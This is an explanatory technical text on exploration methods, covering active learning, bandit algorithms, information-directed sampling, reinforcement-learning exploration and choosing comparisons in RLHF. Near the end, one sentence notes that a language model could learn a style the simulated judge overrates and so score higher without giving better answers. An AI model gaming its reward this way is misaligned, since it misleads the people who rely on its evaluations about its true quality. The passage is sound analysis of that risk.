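The most common strategy, *uncertainty sampling*, fits a rule to the labels so far and asks next about the case the rule is least sure of. Dasgupta shows how it can fail even on a line. In hospital terms, suppose a doctor needs a cut-off on a blood test, above which an infection counts as bacterial. The patients form four groups in order of their test values:

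| Group | Share of patients | Bacterial infections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | None |
| 2 | 5% | All |
| 3 | 5% | Only the upper half of the group |
| 4 | 45% | All |

The best cut-off lies between groups 1 and 2 and misclassifies 2.5% of patients. But a few random labels at the start will probably all come from the two large groups, which puts the first cut-off halfway between them, in group 3. The nearest patients are also in group 3, so the learner keeps requesting their labels and adjusting the cut-off slightly. The cut-off settles in the middle of that group and misclassifies everyone in group 2, an error of 5%. More labels don't correct this, because the learner never requests any from group 2. A greedy bandit learner gets stuck in the same way when it drops a good arm after early bad luck.

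*Disagreement-based selection* avoids the trap by considering all the rules that still fit. After the first few labels, any cut-off between the two large groups fits the data, and these cut-offs disagree about group 2, so the learner asks about it. The simplest version asks about every case on which the remaining rules disagree, without looking for the most informative one, and infers the other labels. With the town's 1,000 evenings in random order, it asks only when an evening is closer to the true threshold than any earlier one on the same side. This happens about 14 times on average, while binary search needs ten questions.

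That version assumes that some rule fits all the data, but no cut-off does for the four groups. A refinement keeps every rule whose error so far is within a margin of the lowest. When all the remaining rules agree about a patient, the learner fills in the label itself. If the inferred label is wrong, it changes every remaining rule's error count by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

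Neither version distinguishes a case that splits the remaining rules evenly from one where a single rule predicts a different label from the rest. *BALD*, the method of Houlsby and colleagues, ranks cases by the mutual information between the label and the unknown parameters, which is the epistemic part of the entropy. This equals the expected information gain, but BALD's formula is much easier to compute. With 1,000 candidate cases and two possible labels each, computing the gain directly requires 2,000 updated posteriors, while BALD requires only the current one.

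BALD also avoids wasting labels on noise. Ranking cases by total entropy can make a learner repeatedly request labels that are mostly random. For example, a coin that landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses scores the same as an untossed coin. BALD picks the untossed coin because its bias is still unknown.

The original method retrains the model after each label, which is slow for large neural networks. *BatchBALD* (2019) describes the usual shortcut of requesting labels for several top-scoring cases at once. This method adds up the cases' individual scores, which can count the same information twice. For example, if a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, each toss scores 1 bit, so two tosses score 2 bits in total, even though the second reveals nothing new.

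In practice the gains are much smaller than the threshold example suggests. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) compared ways of learning from few labels and found that active learning improved results by only 1–4% over random selection. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of labelled examples) and semi-supervised learning (which also uses unlabelled examples) improved them by up to 60%. Active learning still helped when added to strong versions of both, so Werner and colleagues recommend it as a last step. Since it also takes a lot of computing time, it makes most sense when each label is expensive, for example when it requires a laboratory test.

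### Finding the best action or earning well meanwhile

Every label takes an active learner the same effort to obtain, whatever the answer. A bandit learner may lose more from a bad action than from a good one, depending on the situation. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) contrast a trial of treatments for a severe disease with a test of several formulas for a skin cream. Every patient who gets the worse treatment in the medical trial is a loss, whereas the cosmetics company cares only about the formula it will finally sell.

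The company's problem is *best-arm identification*. The learner tests arms for $n$ rounds, in which the rewards don't count, and then recommends an arm $J$. The learner's *simple regret* is the gap between the best arm's mean reward and $J$'s, $\mu^* - \mu_J$.

A learner with low cumulative regret can also achieve low simple regret. If it recommends each arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the plays, its expected simple regret is its cumulative regret divided by $n$. For example, a cumulative regret of 88 over 10,000 rounds gives an expected simple regret of 0.0088.

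But very low cumulative regret also prevents fast identification. Bubeck and colleagues prove that if a learner's cumulative regret is at most of order $\varepsilon(n)$ for all arms with rewards of 0 or 1, then for any three or more such arms with different rates below 1, in some order, its expected simple regret is at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best two arms and $D$ is a constant. For UCB1 and similar methods, $\varepsilon(n) = \ln n$, so the bound is proportional to $n^{-D}$ and falls only as a power of $n$. If the learner simply plays all arms equally often, its simple regret falls exponentially.

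The proof relies on the probability of misleading data. If the best arm fails every time the learner tries it, the learner has no reason to recommend it. The probability of this falls exponentially with the number of tries. But a learner with low cumulative regret plays arms that look inferior only about $\ln n$ times in $n$ rounds, so the probability falls only as a power of $n$.

With two arms whose success rates are 0.6 and 0.5, a learner near the Lai–Robbins limit has a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance of misjudging which is better over 10,000 rounds. Playing each arm 5,000 times reduces that chance to less than 1 in $10^{20}$ but raises regret from about 45 to 500. Few applications need that much certainty. Bubeck and colleagues also find that when $n$ is small or moderate, methods designed for low cumulative regret can identify good arms better than testing every arm equally.

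Testing many arms equally wastes effort on clearly bad ones. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes *Successive Rejects*, which divides testing into phases and drops the worst remaining arm after each. The number of tests it needs to find the best arm depends on $\sum_i 1/\Delta_i^2$, where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between arm $i$ and the best. For gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the terms are 100, 25 and 6.25, so the runner-up contributes most of the sum.

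### Information-directed sampling

When rewards during learning do count, the learner must weigh what an action costs now against what it teaches. *Information-directed sampling* (IDS), from Russo and Van Roy, does this with a single ratio. Let $A^*$ be the best action, which the learner doesn't know. For each action $a$, the learner computes two numbers from its posterior: the expected regret $\Delta(a)$ of taking $a$ now, and the information gain $g(a)$ about $A^*$. It then chooses the probabilities $\pi$ that minimize

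$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\big(\sum_a \pi(a)\,\Delta(a)\big)^2}{\sum_a \pi(a)\,g(a)},$$

and draws its action from them. Because $g$ measures information about the best action and not about everything unknown, IDS never experiments in the shop example. The best selection is certain from the start, so there is nothing to learn about it.

The two drugs show how the ratio works. When A has a 20% chance of being the good drug, its expected regret is 0.20 and its information gain is 0.12 bits. B's expected regret is 0.05, but it teaches nothing. If the learner plays A with probability $q$, the ratio is

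$$\frac{(0.05 + 0.15q)^2}{0.12q},$$

which is lowest at $q = 1/3$. IDS therefore gives A to a third of patients until a result comes in. If the first patient on A recovers, it plays A every time, and if not, $q$ falls to 1/11.

Without the square in the numerator, the ratio would always be lowest at $q = 1$, and the learner would keep testing A as long as any doubt remained. The randomness also matters, because a rule that always picks B when A's chance is 20% would never get new data and would pick B forever. Mixing two actions is always enough to reach the minimum, however many actions there are.

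### A revealing action that is never the best

Thompson sampling plays each action with the probability that it is the best, and UCB plays the one with the highest plausible reward. Neither plays an action that is certain to be inferior, even if doing so would reveal which action is best. Russo and Van Roy construct a case with $K$ ordinary actions, exactly one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. An additional action, number 0, gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the best action, so a reward of 0.05 means that action 10 is the best.

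With $K = 100$, the figures for the first round are:

| Action | Expected regret | Information gain (bits) | Squared regret per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary action | 0.990 | 0.08 | 12.1 |
| Action 0 | 0.974 | 6.64 | 0.14 |

IDS takes action 0 once, learns which action is best, and takes that action from then on, for a total expected regret of 0.974. Action 0 can never give a reward above 0.5, so Thompson sampling and UCB never choose it. They try the ordinary actions one by one, with an expected regret of 49.5. Even a greedy learner would do better than those two here, because action 0 happens to have the highest expected reward in the first round.

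In a second example, which needs no special action, an investor divides a stake equally among any number of 1,024 projects, only one of which pays. Every split has the same expected return in the first round, but backing half the projects reveals which half contains the winner. IDS halves the remaining candidates each round and finds the winner in ten rounds. The best investment puts the whole stake in the winning project, so Thompson sampling and UCB back one project at a time and may need more than 1,000 rounds to find it.

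### The regret bound

If the ratio $\Psi$ never exceeds $\lambda$, the regret in each round is at most $\sqrt{\lambda g_t}$, where $g_t$ is the information gained in round $t$. The learner cannot gain more information about $A^*$ in total than the entropy $H(A^*)$ it started with. Adding up the rounds and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}_T] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\lambda g_t} \;\le\; \sqrt{\lambda\, H(A^*)\, T}.$$

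For rewards between 0 and 1 and entropy in natural logarithms, Russo and Van Roy prove that $\lambda$ is at most $K/2$ for $K$ actions in general, $d/2$ if rewards are linear in $d$ features, and $1/2$ under full feedback. With 100 actions, all equally likely to be the best, and 10,000 rounds, the resulting regret bounds are about 1,517 in general, 339 with five features, and 152 under full feedback. The last matches Hedge's bound for 100 experts. If the prior gives a few actions a higher probability of being the best, its entropy is lower, and so are all three bounds.

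Thompson sampling satisfies the same bounds, so they do not show that IDS is better. The bounds are also averages over the learner's prior, so they do not apply if the prior excludes the true situation.

### Cost and approximations

The evidence for IDS on ordinary bandits comes from simulations. In one, Russo and Van Roy used ten arms with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and 1,000 rounds:

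| Method | Mean regret | Median regret | Exceeded in 5% of runs | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 18.0 | 13.3 | 51.9 | 0.011 |
| Bayes UCB | 22.8 | 20.1 | 47.0 | 0.00013 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 25.3 | 53.9 | 0.000025 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 11.9 | 204.2 | 0.000036 |
| UCB1 | 130.7 | 131.6 | 160.4 | 0.000008 |

Bayes UCB uses a high quantile of the posterior as its index. IDS has the lowest mean regret, but its regret in bad runs is no lower than that of Bayes UCB. The knowledge gradient has the lowest median regret but by far the highest regret in bad runs, because it usually finds a good arm quickly but sometimes never finds one. The test favours the Bayesian methods because their prior was exactly the distribution that generated the arms.

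Information-directed sampling took over 400 times as long per decision as Thompson sampling. Its computing time grows with the square of the number of arms, and with 70 arms each decision took 0.19 seconds. That is fast enough for a hospital but too slow for a busy website. For more complicated models, computing the exact information gain requires integrals over many dimensions.

One approximation replaces the integrals with averages over hypotheses drawn from the posterior. Another replaces $g(a)$ with the variance of $a$'s expected reward across the possible identities of the best action. For rewards between 0 and 1, this variance is at most half the information gain, so a high value means the action must be informative. The general and linear regret bounds still hold for the variance version, and its mean regret in the simulation was 18.1.

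A third option is to measure information about all the unknown parameters $\theta$, which is sometimes simpler to compute. The regret bound then contains $H(\theta)$ instead of $H(A^*)$. In the shop with 100 products, $H(\theta)$ is about 525 bits, while $H(A^*)$ is zero.

Russo and Van Roy left open whether IDS reaches the Lai–Robbins limit in long games, though it appeared to in their simulations. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (2020) later developed a version for linear rewards that reaches the corresponding limit.

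### Bayesian optimisation

Engineers often need to find the best setting for a process that is expensive to test, such as the temperature at which to harden an alloy. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process, to the test results so far. It then chooses the next test by using the model to score each candidate setting with a formula called an *acquisition function*.

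A popular choice is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a setting would beat the best value so far, counting a worse result as zero. Say the best alloy so far has a strength of 0.70. The model predicts 0.68 for one new setting, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.60 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The expected improvements are about 0.002 and 0.023, so the engineer should test the second setting, although its predicted strength is lower.

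Srinivas and colleagues' GP-UCB scores each action by an upper confidence bound (UCB). In Russo and Van Roy's ten-arm simulation, the version of GP-UCB with the theoretical guarantee had a mean regret of 157.6, compared with 53.8 after they tuned the width of its confidence bounds. They consider simple scores like UCB and expected improvement very effective when the unknown function is smooth, because good settings then lie near other good settings. But these scores do not count indirect information, so a learner using them would ignore an action that is useful only for what it reveals about other actions. With other acquisition functions, the learner chooses the test that is most informative about where the optimum lies.

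Some qualities cannot be measured with an instrument. Cercola and colleagues give the example of car suspension. A driver can say which of two settings is more comfortable but cannot assign a number to comfort. *Preferential* Bayesian optimisation infers a hidden comfort score from such comparisons and chooses the next pair of settings for the driver to compare.

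## Exploring when actions have lasting effects

In a Markov decision process (MDP), unlike in a bandit problem, an action also affects what the agent can observe next.

A combination lock with 20 steps and two buttons shows why this matters. At each step, one button moves the lock to the next step and the other resets it to the start. The correct button varies between steps without any pattern. The agent can see which step the lock is on, but it gets a reward of 1 only after 20 correct presses in a row.

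Random pressing opens the lock about once in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ attempts. An agent that remembers what each press did and heads for the first untested step needs 11 attempts on average. At each step it either guesses right or learns the correct press from one failure, so it fails about 10 times, and at most 20, before it opens the lock. With 100 steps it would need at most 101 attempts, while random pressing would take about $10^{30}$.

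Researchers still test algorithms on such locks. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses two, with rewards of 0.25 and 1, so an agent that has opened the first lock must give up a sure reward to work on the second.

### Why bandit methods fall short

A bandit algorithm could treat each of the 1,048,576 button sequences as an arm. UCB1 starts by playing every arm once, so it would do little better than random pressing. UCB1 doesn't take into account that two sequences with the same first ten presses have the same result through the tenth press.

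The alternative is to run a separate bandit algorithm at each step. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how this fails. In its example, adapted here to the lock, each correct press carries a penalty of 0.0005, and opening the lock brings a gain of 1 or a loss of 1 with equal probability. A greedy agent never opens the lock, because the expected gain is zero and the presses are penalized. An agent that also values information, but looks only one press ahead, gives up as well. Once it knows what both buttons do at step 1, pressing the correct one again brings a small penalty and gives it no immediate information.

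With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, epsilon-greedy presses the penalized button with probability 5% at each step, so its chance of making all 20 presses in a row is about 1 in $10^{26}$. The lock requires *deep exploration*, which means taking an action because it leads to a place where the agent can learn something later.

Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2018), in *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL*, found the same pattern with neural networks. On lock-like chains, epsilon-greedy learned slowly when the chain was short and not at all when it was long. Agents that predicted a range of possible future rewards, and favoured actions whose range had a high upper end, consistently solved a chain of 100 steps. The chain contained no randomness, though. In a noisy environment, part of that range would come from chance, which is no reason for the agent to be optimistic.

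### R-max

Optimism about untested actions made UCB1 work, and Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, extend it to planning. Their algorithm keeps a model of the environment that starts out far too favourable:

1. Mark every state–action pair as unknown. In the model, an unknown pair pays the highest possible reward, $R_{\max}$, and leads to an imaginary state that pays $R_{\max}$ for ever.
2. Compute the plan that earns the most in this model over the next $T$ steps.
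3. Follow the plan and record the rewards and the states it leads to.
4. After $K$ trials of a pair, mark it as known, replace its imaginary entry with the recorded results, and return to step 2.

The lock has 40 state–action pairs, and $K = 1$ is enough because each button always has the same effect at a given step. Suppose the agent has tested both buttons at steps 1 to 7. Its model contains no reward in those steps, but it assigns $R_{\max}$ to the untested buttons at step 8. The best plan under this model is therefore to make seven correct presses, which earn no reward, and then try a new button. R-max isn't given the fact that one button at each step must be wrong, so it eventually tests all 40 pairs. It fails 20 times in total and then opens the lock on every attempt.

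The proof that this works in general considers two cases. If the plan is likely to reach an unknown pair, the agent will probably learn something new, which can happen only a limited number of times. If the plan avoids unknown pairs, the model is accurate along the agent's path, so the agent earns about as much reward as it expects. No other plan can be much better, because the model overestimates the value of everything unknown.

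*The many faces of optimism* (2008) names R-max and its predecessor, E³, as the first algorithms with polynomial time bounds for finding near-optimal policies. These bounds can still be very large. Brafman and Tennenholtz's proof requires $K$ trials of every state-action pair. For an environment with 20 states, a 20-step horizon, rewards up to 1 and an error of 0.01, $K$ is at least $160{,}000^3$, or about $4 \times 10^{15}$. The proof covers any amount of randomness, and anyone using the algorithm would choose a much smaller $K$.

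### UCRL2 and the diameter

R-max treats a pair as completely unknown until its $K$th trial and completely known afterwards. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, which makes this change gradual. UCRL2 puts a confidence interval around each estimated reward and a similar margin around each set of transition probabilities. It then picks the MDP within these margins that offers the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for that MDP. It plans again when the total number of trials of some pair has doubled since the last plan.

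The regret bound depends on how hard it is to get around. The *diameter* $D$ of an MDP is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, using the fastest policy for that journey:

$$D = \max_{s \ne s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\right].$$

A finite diameter means that the agent can reach every state from every other state. The lock has a diameter of 19, the number of presses from step 1 to step 20. If correct presses failed 10% of the time and reset the lock, it would still have 20 states, but its diameter would rise to 64.

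For $S$ states and $A$ actions, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret after $T$ steps is at most

$$34\, D S \sqrt{A\,T \ln(T/\delta)}.$$

Regret here is the shortfall from the best achievable average reward, which for the lock is 1/20 per press. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is uninformative for the 20-step lock until about 4 trillion presses, because before then even an agent that never opens the lock has less regret than the bound allows. Random pressing opens the lock after about 2 million presses on average. For a 100-step lock, the bound becomes informative after about $10^{17}$ presses, while random pressing needs about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$. The bound is therefore useful for showing how the difficulty grows with length, but it predicts learning time poorly.

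The same paper proves that every algorithm has regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ on some MDP. Ignoring constants and logarithms, UCRL2's bound is higher by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$, or about 19 for the lock. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) narrowed this gap when each action can lead to only a few next states. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) presented a related algorithm that closes it except for logarithmic factors.

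The diameter appears in these bounds because exploration can take the agent into a bad region, and getting back may take up to $D$ steps. If the agent can enter a state that it can never leave, $D$ is infinite and the bounds guarantee nothing. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that, in this case, an efficient learner without prior knowledge cannot achieve logarithmic regret.

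### Posterior sampling

Thompson sampling extends to MDPs as *posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (PSRL). Before each episode, the agent draws one MDP from its posterior. It computes the best policy for that MDP, follows it to the end of the episode, and updates the posterior with what it saw. If the agent knows that exactly one button is correct at each step of the lock, it draws a full combination that fits its results so far, tries it, and learns from the press that fails. It opens the lock on the 11th attempt on average, like the agent that heads for untested steps.

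Keeping the same draw for the whole episode is essential. In the version where opening the lock may bring a gain or a loss, an agent that has drawn "gain" carries on to the end and finds out which it is. If it made a new draw at every step, it would have to draw "gain" 20 times in a row to get there, and the chance of that is again about one in a million.

In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) proved a regret bound for PSRL, one of the first for a method not based on optimism. They also compared PSRL with UCRL2 on RiverSwim, a row of six states with a small reward at the left end and a much larger one at the right. The agent can always swim left, but swimming right, against the current, often fails. Over 10,000 steps without resets, PSRL's regret was 106 and UCRL2's was 3,640.

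UCRL2 does worse because it sets a margin for each state-action pair separately, so its optimistic MDP combines the most favourable plausible values for every pair. PSRL draws a single MDP from the posterior, which is unlikely to be that favourable for every pair. PSRL also had lower regret on randomly generated MDPs, but that test favoured it because the researchers drew the MDPs from PSRL's own prior.

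*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) argued that PSRL's advantage is general and conjectured that it achieves the best possible rate. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, September 2026) proved the conjecture. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the leading term of PSRL's regret is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, ignoring logarithms, and no algorithm can improve on this for every prior. The earlier bound that covered all priors was larger by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, which is 10 for 100 states. Like the bounds for Thompson sampling, the new bound is on regret averaged over the agent's prior. It also assumes that the agent can sample from the exact posterior.

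That is rarely possible in a large environment. Osband and colleagues (2017) avoid modelling the environment by using randomized value functions. The agent adds random noise to its past data, fits its estimates of future reward to the result, and acts on those estimates for a whole episode. Arumugam and Griffiths instead have a language model describe a plausible environment in words.

### Curiosity rewards

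All these guarantees assume that the agent can list its states and return to them. In a video game, nearly every screen is new in some detail, so almost every visit count would be 0 or 1. Designers of agents for such problems usually add a bonus to the reward,

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{bonus}},$$

and let an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximize the sum. The bonus is often called a curiosity or intrinsic reward. If states do recur, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is a common choice, where $n$ is the number of visits.

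*Pseudo-counts* extend this to states that are merely similar. The agent trains a model that gives each screen a probability. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it once more, and $\rho'$ the probability afterwards. If these were simple frequencies, $n$ visits in $m$ steps would give $\rho = n/m$ and $\rho' = (n+1)/(m+1)$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

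If the probability rises from 0.010 to 0.011, the screen counts as having had about ten visits, even if the agent has never seen that exact screen before.

With *prediction error*, the agent predicts the next observation from the current one and its action, and the bonus is the squared error. Errors are usually larger in unfamiliar places, so the bonus rewards visiting them without a model of how common each screen is.

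*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) also uses prediction error as the bonus, but changes what the agent predicts. One network has fixed random weights and turns each screen $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. A second network, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is $\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2$. The numbers are arbitrary, but the second network matches them closely only on screens similar to those it has trained on. In a test with handwritten digits, the error on one digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

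*Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) tested random network distillation (RND) on a lock that random actions would open with a probability of $10^{-100}$, and RND's best run got 60% of the way. The paper's method, which rewards errors in predicting quantities further into the future, completed the lock in every run. After a wrong action, the future becomes easy to predict, so the bonus disappears.

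### The noisy TV

Burda and colleagues describe a weakness of prediction error with a thought experiment. Suppose a maze contains a television that shows fresh, unpredictable static each time the agent presses a button. The agent's bonus is its squared prediction error. For the static, this is 1 even with the best possible prediction. In a newly found room, it starts at 1 and halves with each visit, so the room gives a total bonus of at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$. If the next new room is ten steps away, the agent can earn 10 by pressing the button instead of walking there, so it stays in front of the television.

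This is the mistake of confusing aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty, and the bonuses differ in how well they avoid it:

| Bonus | What happens at the television |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | Stays at 1 |
| Count of exact screens | Stays high, because every picture is new |
| RND | Falls once the second network has learned how the first responds to static |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | Falls towards 0 as all members learn to predict the average picture |
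| Prediction error minus predicted noise | Falls to 0 if the noise estimate is right |
| Learning progress | Falls to 0, because the error stops shrinking |

RND's target is deterministic, so the same image always gives the same output. But each frame of TV static is a new input. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) counts RND among the methods that need very large amounts of data before they filter out noise.

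Hou and colleagues' method rewards *learning progress*, the fall in the logarithm of the prediction error since the model's last update. When the error in a room drops from 1 to 0.5, the bonus is $\ln 1 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. At the television the error is 1 before and after, so the bonus is 0. A second network estimates the earlier error, so the agent doesn't have to store the old model. They prove that, with Gaussian noise and some further conditions, the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. In noisy test environments, their agent explored more of a 3D maze than competing methods and scored higher on Atari games.

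Learning progress can also be zero where there is still something to learn, if the model is too simple to represent the pattern.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Most of these methods became known through Atari games, especially Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores an underground temple. Its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, and early deep reinforcement learning agents often scored nothing. In 2016, agents that used pseudo-counts found about half of the 24 rooms on the first level.

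In 2018, RND agents that received no reward from the game found more than half the rooms. With the game's reward added, the best agent often found 22 rooms and sometimes finished the level. Burda and colleagues believed RND was the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. A typical training run took 1.97 billion frames, which is more than a year of play at normal speed.

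The agents explored more rooms when their curiosity rewards continued after "game over", so that the only penalty for dying was the time it took to walk back. This design relies on the game always being able to restart, which limits how far the result applies outside games.

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, relies on restarts even more heavily. They argued that curious agents lose track of promising places once the bonus on the way there has worn off, and that random actions keep them from getting back. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has found, grouping screens that look alike at low resolution. It picks a place from the archive, restores the game to that point, explores from there at random, and saves any new places it finds. On the 20-step lock, an agent that always restored the furthest point would need about two presses per step, or 40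 in total, without any planning.

Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and over 650,000 when the researchers supplied knowledge about the game, such as the agent's position. Its best run reached nearly 18 million, far above the human record. A second phase trained a network to imitate the solutions so that they would work when the game contained some randomness. Go-Explore explored by restoring earlier game states, which is impossible in a hospital or with a physical robot. A later version instead trained the agent to return to those states itself.

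After that, researchers no longer focused mainly on high scores in these games. Hou and colleagues (2025), for example, use Atari to test whether curiosity still works when noise is added. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists curiosity rewards among the ways to make language models explore during training.

### Mapping an environment before the task is known

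In *reward-free exploration*, an agent explores before anyone has decided what it should do. It first acts for a number of episodes without any reward. It then receives one or more reward functions and must compute a good policy for each from the data it has already collected.

R-max needs only a small change for this. The model gives a reward of 1 for every unknown state-action pair and 0 for every known one, so the agent keeps moving toward pairs it has not tested. On the lock, it fails 20 times and then has a complete map. If someone then asks it to stop the lock at step 12, it can do so on the first try.

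Chi Jin and colleagues defined the general problem in 2020. For each state, their method learns a policy that reaches it as often as possible, then collects data with a mixture of these policies. It can ignore states that no policy reaches often, because they hardly affect the value of any policy. The number of episodes it needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy for any reward function is proportional to $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ times a power of the episode length.

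With a single known reward, the number of episodes grows with $S$ instead of $S^2$, so mapping 100 states for every possible task takes on the order of 100 times as many episodes. Jin and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this extra factor of $S$. An agent with one task needs to know only the average value of the next state, but an agent that must be ready for any task needs the probability of each possible next state, since a later reward may depend on any of them. The extra episodes are worthwhile if many tasks will share the same environment, but wasteful if the agent will only need one route through it.

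## Choosing which human judgements to collect

In reward-free exploration, someone eventually gives the agent a reward function. Nobody can write one down for a good answer to any question, so developers of language models estimate one from human choices. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model writes two responses to a prompt and a person picks the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each response a score $r$ that predicts these choices:

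$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

This formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*. People pick the first response 73% of the time when it leads by 1 point, and 88% of the time when it leads by 2. The language model is then trained to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A popular shortcut, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

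The collection methods differ in which version of the language model writes the responses. In *offline* RLHF, the original model writes all of them. In *periodic* RLHF, developers retrain the model after each large set of choices, and the new version writes the responses for the next set. In *online* RLHF, developers update both the language model and the reward model a little after every small batch. Offline collection suffers from distribution shift, because the language model changes as it improves and soon writes responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

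### Efficient exploration at Google DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues compared these methods on a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts. Each prompt yielded one choice, and the choices came in batches of 64. In the offline method, the original model wrote every response. The periodic method used eight successive versions of the model to write the responses, and the online method used 3,125.

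Their best method adds exploration to online RLHF. For each prompt, the language model writes sixteen responses. The reward model has an ensemble of 100 small networks that share most of their parameters, and each predicts which response a judge would choose in every possible pair. A judge then compares the pair for which these predictions vary most.

If all 100 members predict 50% for a pair, the pair is like the coin with 1,000 tosses, and a judgement on it would teach the reward model little. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the choice will show which half is closer to the truth. For a prompt asking whether a remark about water in vegetables was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The researchers call this way of choosing pairs information-directed exploration. Unlike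 information-directed sampling, it does not weigh information against regret.

In online RLHF, performance was known to rise for a while and then collapse. Each update changes the language model's probability of giving a response in proportion to $p - \tfrac12$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that a judge would prefer that response to the other one. If $p = 0.8$ for the better response, the training signal is +0.3 for that response and −0.3 for the worse one. The *affirmative nudge* adds a small positive number to both signals. A nudge of 0.05 changes them to +0.35 and −0.25, so the update encourages the better response more than it discourages the worse one.

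This nudge prevented the collapse in the experiments. Going back to an earlier version of the model or lowering the learning rate also helped, but gave worse final results. Asghari and colleagues do not explain why the nudge works. One possible reason is that lowering the probability of a poor response does not control where that probability goes, and some of it may go to even worse text.

The full method used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000. Performance here means the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that a judge prefers the trained model's response to the original model's.

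Part of this tenfold gain comes from online updating alone. The plain online method also generates sixteen responses per prompt, but selects two at random for judgement. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, the plain online and periodic methods both improve on offline RLHF but do not match the full method. The rest of the gain therefore comes mainly from choosing which pairs to judge. Asghari and colleagues plot each method's results as curves but give a multiple only for the full method, so the size of each contribution is less clear.

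Online updating also depended on the reward model. The versions tested without one did only somewhat better than offline RLHF. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as an open problem how to account for uncertainty about rewards without estimating them explicitly.

The work builds on *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which trained the reward model but not the language model. Its best method, a form of Thompson sampling, drew two reward functions from the ensemble and compared the responses that each scored highest.

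### Simulated judges and an extrapolated gain

The 2026 experiment simulated all its human judgements. A reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, itself trained on human feedback, scored the responses in each pair, and a random draw with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula picked the preferred one. Asghari and colleagues argue that this simulator is much larger than the Gemma models, so its choices may be complex enough for the results to carry over to people.

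But the simulated choices follow exactly the formula that the learner assumes, which human choices may not. The same simulator also scored the final models. If it overrates some style of answer, a language model that learns to use that style gets a higher score without giving better answers.

The paper's most striking number is a 1,000-fold gain: one million choices with exploration would match one billion offline. This is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rate after $n$ choices,

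$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

and extended both curves. With only 200,000 training prompts, they had to extend the exploration curve at least fivefold and the offline curve 5,000-fold. Small errors in the fitted $b$ can become very large over that range. The tenfold gain is a measured result for this simulator, while the thousandfold gain is a forecast.

### Optimism about rare responses

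Sixteen samples will almost never include a response that the language model gives once in a million attempts, and choosing well among the samples cannot make up for this. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that the problem can be severe for online DPO, which also compares only responses that the current model writes.

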